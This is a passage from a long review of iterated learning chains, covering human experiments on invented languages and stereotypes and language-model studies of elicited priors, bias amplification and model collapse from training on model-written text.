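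The seeds stopped making a statistically detectable difference after one to four questions. Each of the five seeds was used with only about seven of the 35 people, so the test could have missed a small remaining effect. The later answers resembled the real distributions for most of the six quantities the researchers could check. After allowing for the particular questions people had received, the Bayesian model accounted for 93% of the variation on average and 79% for film running times, where it fitted worst. The two-case model fitted much worse overall, though slightly better for life spans and poem lengths.

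The match with the statistics on films and life spans is stronger evidence than the correlation for the amoebae, because those statistics come from outside the experiment. Where participants' answers differ from the statistics, however, the experiment doesn't show why. For example, their answers had the wrong spread for pharaohs' reigns, which could mean that people are mistaken about pharaohs or that the chain gave a distorted picture of what they believe.

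### Invented languages under different pressures

Language offers far more possible outcomes than straight lines or sets of four amoebae. In *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008) asked participants to learn an "alien" language of written names for 27 pictures. Each picture showed a square, circle or triangle in one of three colours, moving in one of three ways. In each of four chains of ten people, the first participant learned random names, which might combine syllables like "tu" and "ge". Every participant saw names for only 14 of the pictures but then had to name all 27, and those answers became the next participant's language.

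The languages became much easier to learn. Error, measured as how much of each name changed from one participant to the next on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.75 on average. Some of the last participants reproduced their predecessor's language perfectly, including the names of pictures they had never seen. They could do this because the languages had shrunk from 27 names to between two and five, and these names covered orderly groups of pictures. In one chain, everything that moved horizontally was "tuge" and everything that moved in a spiral was "poi". All four languages stopped distinguishing colours.

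In a second experiment, with four more chains of ten participants, Kirby and colleagues added a filter. Whenever one name applied to several pictures, they kept only one of those name-picture pairs, chosen at random, in the next participant's training set. Participants did not know about the filter and had the same task as before. The languages ended with between 12 and 23 words. Error still fell, by 0.43, because some languages developed names with reusable parts. By the ninth generation of one chain, the beginning of nearly every name stood for colour, the middle for shape and the end for movement.

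The filter is a form of selection, and it changed the outcome even though the learners were no different. It probably also narrowed the bottleneck whenever a language was ambiguous, because someone learning a language with ten different words could see at most ten pictures with their names instead of 14.

In a later review, *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, Kirby (2017) acknowledges that computer simulations had led the team to expect languages with reusable parts, but the first experiment produced ambiguous ones. In retrospect, he finds this almost obvious, since a language with a single word is the easiest to learn, and nothing in the first experiment rewarded participants for telling pictures apart.

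Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues (2015), in *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure*, replaced the artificial filter with real communication. Two people learned the same language and then played a game in which one named a picture and the other had to pick it out from several. A new pair then learned the names that one of them had used last. According to Kirby, these languages developed separate parts for an object's shape and its texture. When the same two people kept playing, with no new learners, the random names they started with hardly changed. The pair could memorise them, and the names already distinguished every picture.

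| Pressure on the language | Typical result |
|---|---|
| New learners only | A few ambiguous words |
| Communication only | A separate, unrelated name for each picture |
| New learners and communication | Names built from reusable parts |

*How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty*, a review from the same research group, reports that Beckner and colleagues repeated the work with a more adequate sample size and also found that structure grew. But new generations may not be essential for structure to emerge. Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari (2019) had groups of four people communicate in changing pairs, and structured languages emerged even though no one was replaced. A person with several partners may face some of the same difficulties as a new learner.

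Participants may have been copying English, since they all already spoke a language with reusable parts. Kirby and colleagues replied in 2008 that this habit should then have shaped the languages in both of their experiments, yet those in the unfiltered experiment developed differently. This shows that native language is not the whole explanation, but participants may still have drawn on their own language once the filter had ruled out the easier solution. The 2015 work therefore included simulated learners with no native language, only a general preference for languages with short descriptions, and they produced all three results in the table. A preference for simplicity is enough to explain the outcomes, although the human participants may have had other biases too.

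In a drawing experiment by Tamariz and Kirby, each participant copied an abstract drawing made by the previous person. In some chains the drawing stayed in view, and in others the experimenters took it away before the participant started. The drawings changed in both cases but became simpler only when people had to remember them. Tamariz and Kirby measured simplicity by how far a computer could compress the scanned images. Their paper, *Culture: Copying, Compression, and Conventionality*, concludes that learning causes the simplification, while reproduction adds random changes.

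### Choosing between two words

Learners can also change a language by using its words more consistently. In *The Evolution of Frequency Distributions* (2009), Reali and Griffiths gave people two words for each object, and for some objects one word was more common than the other. Over the generations, learners went from mixing the two words to regularly using one. The bias behind this change was hard to see in any single learner's answers.

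A standard model shows how a preference can be nearly invisible in one generation and still determine the outcome. Navarro, Perfors and colleagues (2017), in *When extremists win*, use a version of it in which a learner's prior works like a number of imagined earlier examples. If the prior counts as a examples of the first word and b of the second, and the learner hears the first word x times out of n, the learner will use it on average in a share of

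(a + x) / (a + b + n)

of later cases. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a and b are both 0.1 and that each learner hears ten uses. Someone who hears the first word seven times will use it 69.6% of the time on average, which looks like faithful copying. Someone who hears each word five times has only a 2% chance of dropping one of them in the next ten uses. Yet in a long chain of samplers with this prior, a learner will use just one word in about 77% of generations.

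This example also shows that a bias can be hard to distinguish from chance. As a and b approach zero, the learner reproduces the heard proportions on average, with random error, but one word still eventually disappears. This is sampling drift, the random change and loss of rare forms that occurs because each generation sees a finite sample. Regular word use at the end of a chain is therefore weak evidence that people prefer regularity, unless it appears faster or more often than drift alone would produce.

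### Gossip and stereotypes

Some later chains returned to Bartlett's interest in what people remember of a story. In *A bias for social information in human cultural transmission* (2006), Mesoudi, Whiten and Dunbar passed written material along chains of participants. Participants recalled more of the gossip about intense personal relationships, and recalled it more accurately, than comparable material about one person's behaviour or the physical environment. The advantage remained in a second experiment, where the texts were equally coherent as stories. Participants recalled everyday social encounters as well as they recalled gossip, so the advantage came from social interaction in general.

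Here the participants' bias mainly affected which details they lost. If a description starts with equal amounts of social and physical detail, a larger share of it will be social after several people have retold it, even if nobody invents anything.

*The spontaneous formation of stereotypes via cumulative cultural evolution*, by Martin, Hutchison and colleagues (2014), is the closest human study to a chain that changes how people describe a kind of agent. The first participants learned random associations between imaginary aliens and personal attributes. As later participants learned from their predecessors' answers, the descriptions became simpler and attributes became associated with whole categories of alien. People could then learn the descriptions more easily and apply them to aliens they had not seen.

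The process resembles the one that reduced 27 names to a few, with attributes in place of words. A category that began with no real basis became useful for predicting what the previous participant would say, so later participants had good reason to learn it. None of them could meet an alien and discover that the stereotype was wrong. Outside the laboratory, people can sometimes check a description against the thing described. In an earlier analysis cited by Navarro and colleagues, Perfors and Navarro found that when the world also influences what learners say, the chain's outcome depends on that evidence as well as on the prior.

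### Inferring a prior from the end of a chain

The success of these experiments has encouraged psychologists to use chains to discover biases that nobody has measured. This use could be criticized as circular. Suppose a chain ends with one word for everything. A researcher concludes that people prefer simple languages, and then uses that preference to explain the outcome. The researcher could have explained any other outcome equally well by inferring a different preference, so the chain has not tested the theory.

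The solution is to use tasks where the bias is already known from other evidence. Studies of individual learners had identified the preference for rising lines before anyone ran the chains, and the ranking of category types was 45 years old when Griffiths and colleagues used it. The distributions of film takings and life spans came from public records. In each of these tasks, a chain could have ended with a result that contradicted the earlier evidence, but most did not.

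This answer is a better defence of the general claim that chains move towards learners' biases than of any particular bias inferred only from a chain. Kirby explained the ambiguous languages after the result had contradicted the team's expectation, so the same experiment could not confirm the explanation. The work with communicating pairs was a better test because the researchers already had a hypothesis about what adding communication would do. There were no existing stereotypes of the aliens to measure, so that experiment could not test a forecast of which stereotype would form. It does support the claim that descriptions become simpler and more categorical.

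Chains are also harder to interpret when learners have different priors. Navarro and colleagues simulated chains in which half the learners strongly expected speakers to ignore a grammatical rule and half weakly expected them to follow it. In the formula above, the first group's prior counted as 11 imagined sentences and the second group's as three. On average, the learners expected 38% of sentences to follow the rule, but with ten sentences passed on in each generation, the chains settled at 27%. This happened because the learners with weak priors adjusted more to what they heard than the others did. A researcher who took 27% to be the typical person's prior would be wrong about both groups and about their average.

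Navarro and colleagues also showed that samplers can amplify a shared prior if they misjudge their evidence. In their example, each juror glimpses the previous juror's vote and treats it as new information, although all of them heard the same trial. Each starts with a 60% leaning towards the plaintiff, but the chain ends with 67% voting that way because the jurors count the same evidence repeatedly. Human participants usually don't know where their training examples came from, so they could easily make similar mistakes.

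Most of these chains were also too short to show whether they had reached a stationary distribution. In one of the filtered language chains, the number of words went from 25 to 13 to 16 over the last three generations, so there is little reason to think it had settled. The tasks gave learners little information, so the seed probably faded faster than it would among people learning a real language, who get far more data than 14 labelled pictures.

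In some chains the seed survived completely. Kirby and colleagues describe work by Horner and colleagues, who showed chimpanzees and children one of two ways to open a puzzle box. Each participant watched the previous one, in chains of up to ten, and the last still used the technique the first had seen. Both techniques worked, so the learners had little reason to switch, and a single demonstration was enough to tell the two apart.

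## Chains of prompted language models, and what counts as a model's prior

Researchers have repeated several of these experiments with language models in place of people. In most of them, the model's weights stay fixed and each generation is a new prompt containing the previous answer, much like the one-person chains in which each answer determined a later question. Such experiments show where one model's biases lead when it is repeatedly prompted with its own output. They are weaker evidence about a successor trained on that output, because the successor starts with a different prior.

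### Three things called a prior

A network trained from random weights favours some patterns over others because of its design and training method. It learns these patterns from fewer examples because they are easier for it to represent or for gradient descent to find. This bias can be called the training prior.

Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, which supply its prior because they already favour some behaviours over others. A few examples may be enough to bring out one behaviour, while another takes thousands.

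Prompting a trained model does not change its weights. In this setting, the model's prior is what it would predict before reading the data in the prompt. This "prompting prior" depends on the instructions as well as the weights.

| Prior | What the learner starts with | What counts as data |
|---|---|---|
| Training prior | Random weights, a network design and a training method | Pretraining text |
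| Fine-tuning prior | Pretrained weights | Fine-tuning examples |
| Prompting prior | A finished model and its instructions | Facts or examples in the prompt |

The same text can be data in one row and part of the prior in the next. For example, obituaries in the pretraining text are data during pretraining. If a user later tells the finished model that a man is 39 and asks how long he will live, his age is the data, and what the model learned from the obituaries is part of its prior.

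Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains*, observed this change of role directly. BERT is an early language model that fills in missing words. The researchers took a sentence, hid one randomly chosen token, let BERT replace it, and repeated this thousands of times. They then compared 5,000 of the resulting sentences with the Wikipedia articles and books BERT was trained on. Word frequency rankings were similar in the two sets, with a correlation of 0.75, or 0.83 for words that appeared more than ten times. BERT's sentences had slightly more nouns and fewer verbs and prepositions than the training text.

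Most of BERT's prompting prior therefore came from its training data. The distortions may reflect its training prior, but the measurement also depends on how researchers run the chain. With a different sampling rule, the same model gave a correlation of only 0.48. The chain also tended to get stuck on some phrases. Once a sentence contained "Papua New Guinea", BERT was unlikely to replace any one of the three words while the other two remained, so Yamakoshi and colleagues occasionally restarted the chain from a blank sentence.

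### What GPT-4 expects

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, tried to measure the prompting prior of OpenAI's GPT-4. In-context learning is a model's ability to adapt its answers to information in the prompt without changing its weights. For life spans, they used the linked questions that Lewandowsky and colleagues had asked people, in which each prediction set the upper limit for the next man's age. They ran 100 chains of 12 predictions for each task. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 1, so that GPT-4 sampled tokens according to the probabilities it assigned them. If its answers are samples from a posterior, the last predictions in the chains are samples from its prior.

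The tasks came from earlier studies of people, and GPT-4's results looked similar to the human ones. For two of the three kinds of task, Zhu and Griffiths compared the two sets of results by eye because the human results were available only as graphs.

Zhu and Griffiths also checked the prior from the chains on a task about causes. GPT-4 read how often a gene was active in DNA fragments exposed to a protein and in fragments not exposed to it, then estimated the strength of the protein's effect. The researchers used the prior to predict GPT-4's answers to new questions of this kind. The predictions correlated 0.86 with the answers when the protein could activate the gene, and 0.79 when it could suppress it. With a uniform prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.72. The chains therefore revealed something about GPT-4 in the suppression case but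 added almost nothing in the activation case. Even for suppression, the average error was slightly larger than with the uniform prior.

The coin-flip task shows how a chain can appear to reveal a prior that may not exist. GPT-4 saw the number of heads in ten flips and predicted the number in another hundred. The predicted rate then became the probability of heads for the next ten flips. Over generations, the predictions moved towards nearly all heads or nearly all tails, and Zhu and Griffiths took this pattern to be GPT-4's prior.

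Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, pointed out that simple copying would give the same pattern. A model that sees seven heads in ten flips and predicts 70 in a hundred is copying the observed rate without adding a prior. The next ten flips will contain seven heads on average, but the number varies by chance, which is called sampling drift, and a chain that reaches zero or ten heads stays there. The average share of heads across many chains stays constant, so the proportion of chains that end at all heads equals the average share of heads in the seed data.

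Drift is also fast enough to matter in 12 generations. If θ is the predicted share of heads, θ × (1 − θ) is 0.25 for a fair coin and 0 at either extreme. With ten flips per generation, copying multiplies the average of θ × (1 − θ) by 1 − 1/10 each generation, which leaves 28% of the starting value after 12 generations.

Cui and Yu tested for copying by starting chains with different numbers of heads. GPT-4o mini's results depended on the seed almost exactly as copying predicts. Chains of Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet clustered around half heads from every seed, and those of Llama 3.1 70B tended towards few heads. GPT-4o's chains ended close to all heads whatever the seed, because the model avoided predicting zero heads, the other sink. For life spans, the seed had no lasting effect on the chains of any of the six models they tested.

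A chain that still depends on its seed has not converged to a prior, but losing that dependence does not prove convergence to one. GPT-4o's chains stopped depending on their seeds, yet Cui and Yu do not think the model has a prior that coins always land heads. Chains of maximisers can also stop depending on the seed without reproducing the maximisers' prior, as in the two-language example. Cui and Yu did not test the original GPT-4, so its extreme predictions could have come from copying, a prior or both.

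Even a perfect sampler can give a misleading result if the computer generates data differently from how the learner expects. *PriorProbe* (2026), a paper on how people recognise facial expressions, identifies this as a weakness of using iterated learning to measure priors. In the life-span task, the computer was equally likely to choose any age up to the predicted age at death. A model that expects people to ask mostly about old men would draw a different conclusion from the same age, so its chain could settle on a distribution other than its prior.

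Zhu and Griffiths also used the method to elicit dates for events such as the arrival of superhuman AI and a colony on Mars. They call the results plausible, but there are no human chains or public records to check them against. Given the problems with coin flips, these dates are best treated as a summary of GPT-4's answers under one procedure.

### Retelling stories and rewriting texts

In 2023, Acerbi and Stubbersfield gave ChatGPT stories like those psychologists had used to study human memory and passed its retellings along a chain. ChatGPT showed biases similar to people's. According to *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*, these included a tendency to keep negative details and details that fitted stereotypes. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a discussion of methods for studying cultural evolution,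 reports that many of the biases found in human chains also appear in language models.

This is probably because the models trained on text shaped by people's habits of selection. A bias in human memory would have become a pattern in the data and then part of a model's prompting prior. But the test stories came from a well-known line of research, so the model may also have trained on descriptions of the expected results.

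Acerbi and Stubbersfield measured how much of each kind of information in the original story survived retelling, which leaves out anything new. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* also counted new material and had 1,068 people rate the emotions in the retellings. People invented more than ChatGPT did, and the overall emotion of the stories stayed fairly stable. The two results are compatible if retellers keep the negative details but add other material that balances them.

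In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran much longer chains. They started with 20 texts written by people, such as scientific abstracts, and ran five chains of 50 generations per text for every combination of model and instruction. The instruction was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. The six models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. Software scored every version for toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length.

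Perez and colleagues then fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final score from its initial one:

final score = I + s × initial score.

The initial text has no influence on the final score if s is 0, and the differences between initial texts survive in full if s is 1. When s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads to a fixed point at I / (1 − s), which Perez and colleagues call an attractor. They define its strength as 1 − |s|. The slope s resembles λ2 in Markov chain theory, but covers 50 generations instead of one. If the slope is positive, a strength of 0.5 means that half of the initial differences remain after 50 generations, which is equivalent to keeping about 98.6% of them in each generation.

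The instruction to continue the text pulled it most strongly towards a fixed point, followed by the instruction to take inspiration from it and then the instruction to rephrase it. This fits the general account of chains, since an instruction to preserve the meaning gives more weight to the data and less to the model's prior. Toxicity had stronger fixed points than the other three properties and soon fell close to zero.

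A model's first response was often a poor predictor of its output at the end of the chain. When the models were told to take inspiration, Mistral 7B wrote less toxic text than Llama 3 8B in the first generation, but after nine generations Llama's text was much less toxic.

Perez and colleagues avoid saying that the models have priors, because they doubt that the term applies to language models as it does to people. Their method makes fewer assumptions than Zhu and Griffiths's and does not require Bayesian learners, but it fits a straight line, which can have only one fixed point. For both Llama models, positivity scores settled into two clusters, so the calculated fixed point may be a score that few texts have.

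### A claim of guaranteed amplification

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* that repeated learning from a model's own output is guaranteed to amplify the biases in its prior. They divide each generation into three phases. In the imitation phase, a learner updates its prior on data from its predecessor. In the interaction phase, it applies what it has learned to a task, which eliminates hypotheses that do not work. In the transmission phase, it picks the most probable remaining hypothesis and produces data for the next learner.

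The interaction phase is a form of selection. Ren and colleagues write H_eff for the set of hypotheses that pass the task. Their first proposition states that after enough generations, every learner's posterior becomes

P(h | d) → 1 if h = h*, and 0 otherwise,

where h* is a peak of the prior within H_eff. If nothing is filtered out, the learners become certain of a hypothesis that the prior favours. With a filter, they become certain of a favoured hypothesis that passes it.

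The second proposition connects this theory to language models. Suppose a model reads examples written by a copy of itself with the same instructions, and then writes more. Ren and colleagues argue that this is equivalent to choosing the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability and then producing examples from it, which would make a prompted language model a maximiser.

Experiments tested the theory on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x7B, using a puzzle about which objects turn on a light. A model might be told that the light was on with objects A, B and C present and off with only B. It had to state a rule that classified each object as "on", "off" or "undetermined", and then generate new examples from the rule. The next generation received only those examples. With five objects, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible rules.

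To create a bias, Ren and colleagues renamed one object "screen" and added a sentence such as "Turn off the screen after the experiment" to the prompt. The sentence was irrelevant to the puzzle, but it made models more likely to classify the screen as "off". Ren and colleagues repeated it in every generation and varied its wording to give six strengths of bias. When only one object turned on the light under the original rule, the probability of "off" rose close to 1 for five of the six strengths. When more objects turned on the light, the examples countered the bias more strongly, and the bias spread less.

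A further experiment added a program that tested each proposed rule against the eight original examples and reported any errors to the model.

| Model | "Screen: off" without the program | "Screen: off" with it | "Screen: off" and all eight examples correct, without it | The same, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, older version | 70% | 80% | 15% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5, newer version | 80% | 100% | 0% | 55% |
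| Claude 3 Haiku | 90% | 90% | 30% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20% | 30% | 10% | 30% |

The program made the final rules more accurate, but it also gave every generation access to the seed, which generations in an ordinary chain do not have. Without the program, the share of runs that ended with the suggested bias ranged from 20% to 90%. The tendency was strong in three of the four models, but it fell short of a guarantee.

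In another task, a model read 20 acronyms with their expansions and wrote 20 more, which became the examples for the next generation. Language models tend to favour common words, and the share of acronyms that were common words rose from 10% to 44%, from 20% to 94%, or from 50% to 96%, depending on the initial mixture. Ren and colleagues then tried passing on only acronyms that were not common words. They report that this pushed the share of common words below its initial level, but the main-text results show this for only one of the five initial mixtures. In three of the others, the share still rose, though by much less than without the filter.

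These experiments show that the chains move towards a bias, but not that they amplify a prior. Showing amplification requires comparing the end of the chain with the prior itself. Ren and colleagues could not measure the prior in the puzzle because the model needed at least one example before it could state a rule. They instead compared the posteriors of the first and sixth generations and found that the models had become more certain.

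Learners can become more certain without amplifying the prior bias. In the example with two languages, a sampler who hears ten utterances is nearly always more than 99% sure which language the predecessor spoke. Yet learners in different chains are confident of different languages, and across many long chains the favoured language still has a share of 0.6, exactly its prior probability.

### What the proofs require

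The guarantee also conflicts with results for simple chains. With a prior of 0.6, the maximisers in the example gave the favoured language a share of 0.5 or 0.95, depending on how much they heard, but never 1. Samplers do not amplify the prior.

Griffiths and Kalish extend the result for samplers to learners who never settle on a single hypothesis. These learners average the predictions of all hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities:

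P(new data | old data) = Σ_h P(new data | h) × P(h | old data).

A learner that averages over hypotheses, weighting each by its posterior probability, gives every possible set of new data the same probability as a learner that picks one hypothesis at random from the posterior and produces data from it. In the long run, a chain of averaging learners therefore produces data in the same proportions as a chain of samplers, and these are the proportions that the prior predicts.

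A prompted language model is arguably better described as averaging than maximising, since it assigns probabilities to all possible continuations. At a temperature of 1, a model whose predictions matched the Bayesian average would reproduce its prior without amplifying it. Lower temperatures favour the most probable tokens and should make the model behave more like a maximiser. Ren and colleagues found that their chains did become certain faster at lower temperatures.

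Their proof that a prompted model maximises assumes many examples in the prompt. As the number of examples grows, the posterior concentrates on the hypothesis that produced them, which is the predecessor's, whatever its prior probability. Samplers, maximisers and averaging learners then all behave alike. If every learner identified its predecessor's hypothesis perfectly, the chain would keep its seed forever and the prior would have no effect. Having enough examples for the second proposition to hold therefore removes the changes that the first proposition needs.

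The proof of the first proposition also assumes plenty of data. A maximiser who receives m items chooses the hypothesis h with the highest value of

(1/m) × log P(h) + the average of log P(item | h) over the m items.

Ren and colleagues replace this average with its expected value under the predecessor's hypothesis. This removes the randomness from the chain and lets them compare it to the EM algorithm, which improves its solution or leaves it unchanged at every step.

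This replacement causes problems, which can be shown with simple arithmetic that is not in the paper. With separate hypotheses, the expected average is highest for the predecessor's own hypothesis. A rival can win only if its advantage in log prior probability is greater than m times its disadvantage in predicting an item. In the example with two languages, language 1 has an advantage of log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 and a disadvantage of 1.76 per utterance when the predecessor speaks language 2. A chain without randomness that starts at language 2 therefore stays there, even with one utterance per generation. Griffiths and Kalish likewise note that EM can stop at a hypothesis other than the best one when the hypotheses are separate alternatives.

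The proposition works better when hypotheses vary continuously. Take maximisers who estimate a number from noisy measurements, with a bell-shaped prior. Without randomness, their estimates creep towards the centre of the prior, as Ren and colleagues predict. In a real chain, each generation also adds new measurement noise. The long-run variance of the estimates, as a fraction of the prior's variance, is

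m / (2m + v),

where v is again the variance of the noise divided by that of the prior. With nine measurements and v = 1, the fraction is 0.47. It rises towards one half as m grows. The estimates cluster more tightly than the prior, so the chain does amplify it, but they never settle on a single value. Extra data reduce the noise, but they also weaken the pull towards the centre.

When each learner receives one item, the appendix itself gives a weaker result, that the outcomes centre approximately on the prior's peak. This agrees with Griffiths and Kalish's description of maximisers and allows the outcomes to vary.

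A chain of maximisers can reach certainty under narrower conditions. If two languages agree on some items and speakers never make mistakes, the chain eventually settles on the language with the higher prior and stays there, because speakers of that language never produce evidence against it, while speakers of the other sometimes produce items that fit both. The light puzzle may come close to this. Its examples often leave an object's role open, and once a model has classified the screen as "off", it generates examples consistent with that choice. The repeated sentence about the screen then settles any remaining doubt the same way. Amplification is therefore plausible for ambiguous tasks, especially at low temperatures, but it does not follow just from a model reading its own output.

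### From a prompted model to a trained successor

In a prompted chain, the same weights produce every generation, and earlier prompts don't affect how the model would respond to a fresh one. The prompting prior therefore stays constant, as the theory requires. Zhu and Griffiths chose in-context learning partly because a model that never trains on its output cannot undergo model collapse.

Training a successor changes the prior that the prompted chain was measuring. Suppose a model tends to shorten stories. A prompted chain would predict shorter and shorter stories, because the model shortens them again in every generation. A successor trained from random weights would learn from both the shortened stories and longer ones written by people. If its training prior favoured neither length, it could learn to produce the same mixture. Its prompting prior would then favour short stories only as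 much as the training text did.

The amount of data differs too. The coin-flip chains passed on ten flips at a time, so the prior or chance could easily dominate. Pretraining uses far more text, which may be enough for the model to reproduce patterns that its training prior does not favour. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples lies in between, but it changes the pretrained weights, whereas a prompt does not. A prompted model's response to a few examples is therefore a poor guide to the effect of training on many more.

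Prompted chains apply more directly to systems in which copies of one model pass text to each other, for example by repeatedly editing a document. They can also indicate what kind of text a model will add to the web after several rounds of rewriting, and so what a later model might be trained on.

The fixed points differ between models, even when the models come from the same company. In the chains run by Perez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 made texts shorter on average, while the newer GPT-4o mini made them longer. The researchers also compared pretrained Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B with their post-trained versions. Post-training lowered the fixed point for length, raised it for difficulty and strengthened the pull towards low toxicity. All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and a developer can move the fixed points with each new round of training.

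## Models trained on earlier models' text: lost variety, filtering and human text

When each model in a chain trains only on its predecessor's text, later models usually write with less variety. This loss of variety is weak evidence for the theory of iterated learning, because chance removes rare forms even when learners have no bias against them. The theory's stronger claim is that the text changes in a direction set by the learners' prior. Keeping old human text in the training data protects a chain well against chance losses, but it may only delay a change that the prior causes.

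### Losing words by chance

Riis describes the simplest form of sampling drift, in which a model learns how common each word is in a corpus of M words and then writes M new words that replace the corpus. A word's expected share stays the same from one corpus to the next, but a word that drops to zero copies cannot return.

A word that appears once in a million-word corpus has a 37% chance of disappearing in one generation, the same as the irregular verb in the earlier example. Over many generations, a word that starts with k copies in a corpus of M words either fills the whole corpus, with probability k/M, or disappears.

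Riis ran a similar process on the works of Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin, using a model that predicts each word from the previous two. After 12 generations, each of which replaced the whole corpus with new text, 41% to 47% of the original vocabulary remained, but no more than 21% of the original three-word sequences did. Sequences disappear faster because the model has to reproduce all three words in the right order. When it no longer has a continuation for a pair of words, it predicts from the last word alone, which makes the prose more generic.

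At least 82% of the vocabulary survived when new text replaced only a quarter of the corpus in each generation. But the text that stayed was a random part of the current corpus, which included earlier models' output. For the simplest model, Riis proves that keeping text this way slows the losses without changing a word's chance of eventually disappearing.

These percentages do not forecast what large language models will lose. Meta's Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, as Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues note in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). In a dataset that large, a token that makes up one in a billion would appear 15,000 times on average. Neural networks can also produce sequences that were not in their training data. Drift is a more serious threat to rare facts, long phrases and anything that passes through a fine-tuning set of a few thousand examples.

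### Changes with a direction

Drift makes chains with the same seed diverge. They lose different words, but each word's average share across many chains stays the same. A prior shifts that average, so researchers need repeated chains to distinguish its effect from drift.

Machine translation offers an example of directional change. Vanmassenhove (2025), in *Losing our Tail, Again*, reports that translation systems favour common forms more than the source text requires. Given the English word "president", they disproportionately chose the French masculine "président" over the feminine "présidente", and the feminine plural "présidentes" vanished after repeated training. Drift could explain the loss of one rare word, but not a consistent preference for the masculine form, because under drift each form would be chosen, on average, in proportion to its existing share.

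The direction may also come from how a model generates text, even if its learning is unbiased. Suppose a model learns perfectly that people use one expression 80% of the time and an alternative 20% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. Generating at temperature τ raises these odds to the power 1/τ. At a temperature of 0.8, the odds in the new text are 5.7 to 1, and after the next model learns from that text and writes its own, they are 8.7 to 1. After ten generations they are about 400,000 to 1. (This arithmetic treats the choice between the two expressions as a single token.)

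Many experiments also use nucleus sampling, which excludes the least probable tokens at each step. Both settings systematically remove rare forms. In Griffiths and Kalish's terms, they are part of the production algorithm, so an experimenter who uses them cannot attribute all of the resulting change to the learners' prior.

### Model collapse and the case for keeping old text

The best-known early statement of model collapse is a paper by Shumailov and colleagues, which circulated in 2023 and appeared in *Nature* in 2024. The paper's central claim, as summarised in *Context Collapse* (2026), is that indiscriminate training on model-written text causes irreversible defects, as rare events disappear and the model's behaviour narrows.

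Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected that most such studies threw away the old data in every generation, whereas the web keeps old pages and adds new ones. To compare the two cases, they pretrained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on a set of simple children's stories. They sampled as much text from each model as the original set contained, then trained the next model from random weights, either on this text alone or on this text plus the previous training set.

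The models became worse at predicting held-out stories in every generation with replacement, but stayed as good or improved slightly with accumulation. The larger training set under accumulation does not fully explain this difference, because models trained on an equally large set written entirely by the previous model still got worse, though more slowly.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with a proof about linear regression, in which each generation fits a line to noisy data from the previous generation's line. With replacement, every generation adds the same amount of expected error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of generations. With accumulation, the batch from generation i is only about 1/i of the training set, and its contribution to the squared error shrinks with 1/i². The sum

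1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

never exceeds 1.65, so the error stays bounded however long the chain. If the training set grows but contains only the latest model's text, the terms shrink with 1/i instead. Their sum grows without limit, though only as fast as a logarithm.

The experiment did not test human text, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories. It supports keeping the original data, whether people or models wrote them. In a test with images of faces, accumulation gave only partial protection. The error still rose slowly over the generations, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

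By 2026 the two sides disagreed less. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) treats collapse as inevitable for models trained only on synthetic data, and lists accumulation among the remedies. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) accepts that enough human text prevents collapse, but says that small, fixed proportions are not enough and that how much is needed is still an open question.

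Some of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use "collapse" to mean error that keeps growing, and a chain can avoid that but still do worse than it would without synthetic data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that accumulation produces a worse final model than training on real data alone. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. Both results are compatible with a limit on the error, since a model can stop improving without getting worse.

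### A software setting that imitates collapse

The speed of collapse is also in doubt. Theory predicts gradual change, but in some experiments models repeated the same phrases within ten generations. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) traced one such rapid loss of variety to the random numbers their software used.

To choose a token, the program vLLM draws a random number for every token in the model's vocabulary and picks the token with the highest ratio of probability to random number. A researcher can make the results repeatable by fixing the seed that determines these numbers. But if every prompt in a batch gets the same seed, every response uses the same random numbers at the same position. Tokens with low numbers then appear in many unrelated texts. A model trained on those texts learns to favour these tokens, and sampling from it with the same seed makes them even more frequent.

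Liu and Han built reinitialised chains from eight small models. In each generation, a model continued 4,200 passages from Wikipedia, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on 2,100 of those continuations. When every text in every generation used the same random numbers, the proportion of distinct four-word sequences in StableLM-2-1.6B's output fell from 98% to 15% in three generations. It ended at 95% when the texts shared numbers that changed each generation, and above 99% when each text had its own. The seven models that lost variety quickly with shared, repeated numbers all kept it when each text had its own.

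The same was true when three different models trained on a common pool of their output, which is relevant to the question Dolezal and colleagues raised about unrelated models. With independent random numbers, none lost its variety. But a three-generation test cannot rule out slower losses.

With the correction, training on synthetic text still harmed some models. Five of the eight changed slowly, as theory predicts, but the other three became incoherent within three generations. Their word sequences stayed varied, so counting distinct phrases would not have revealed the failure.

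Liu and Han also found signs of the shared-number problem in data released with one peer-reviewed study of model collapse. They did not show that it explains the older results in general, and some other programs draw separate random numbers for each text. Still, researchers who report rapid collapse now need to rule out this problem.

### Structure that rises before it falls

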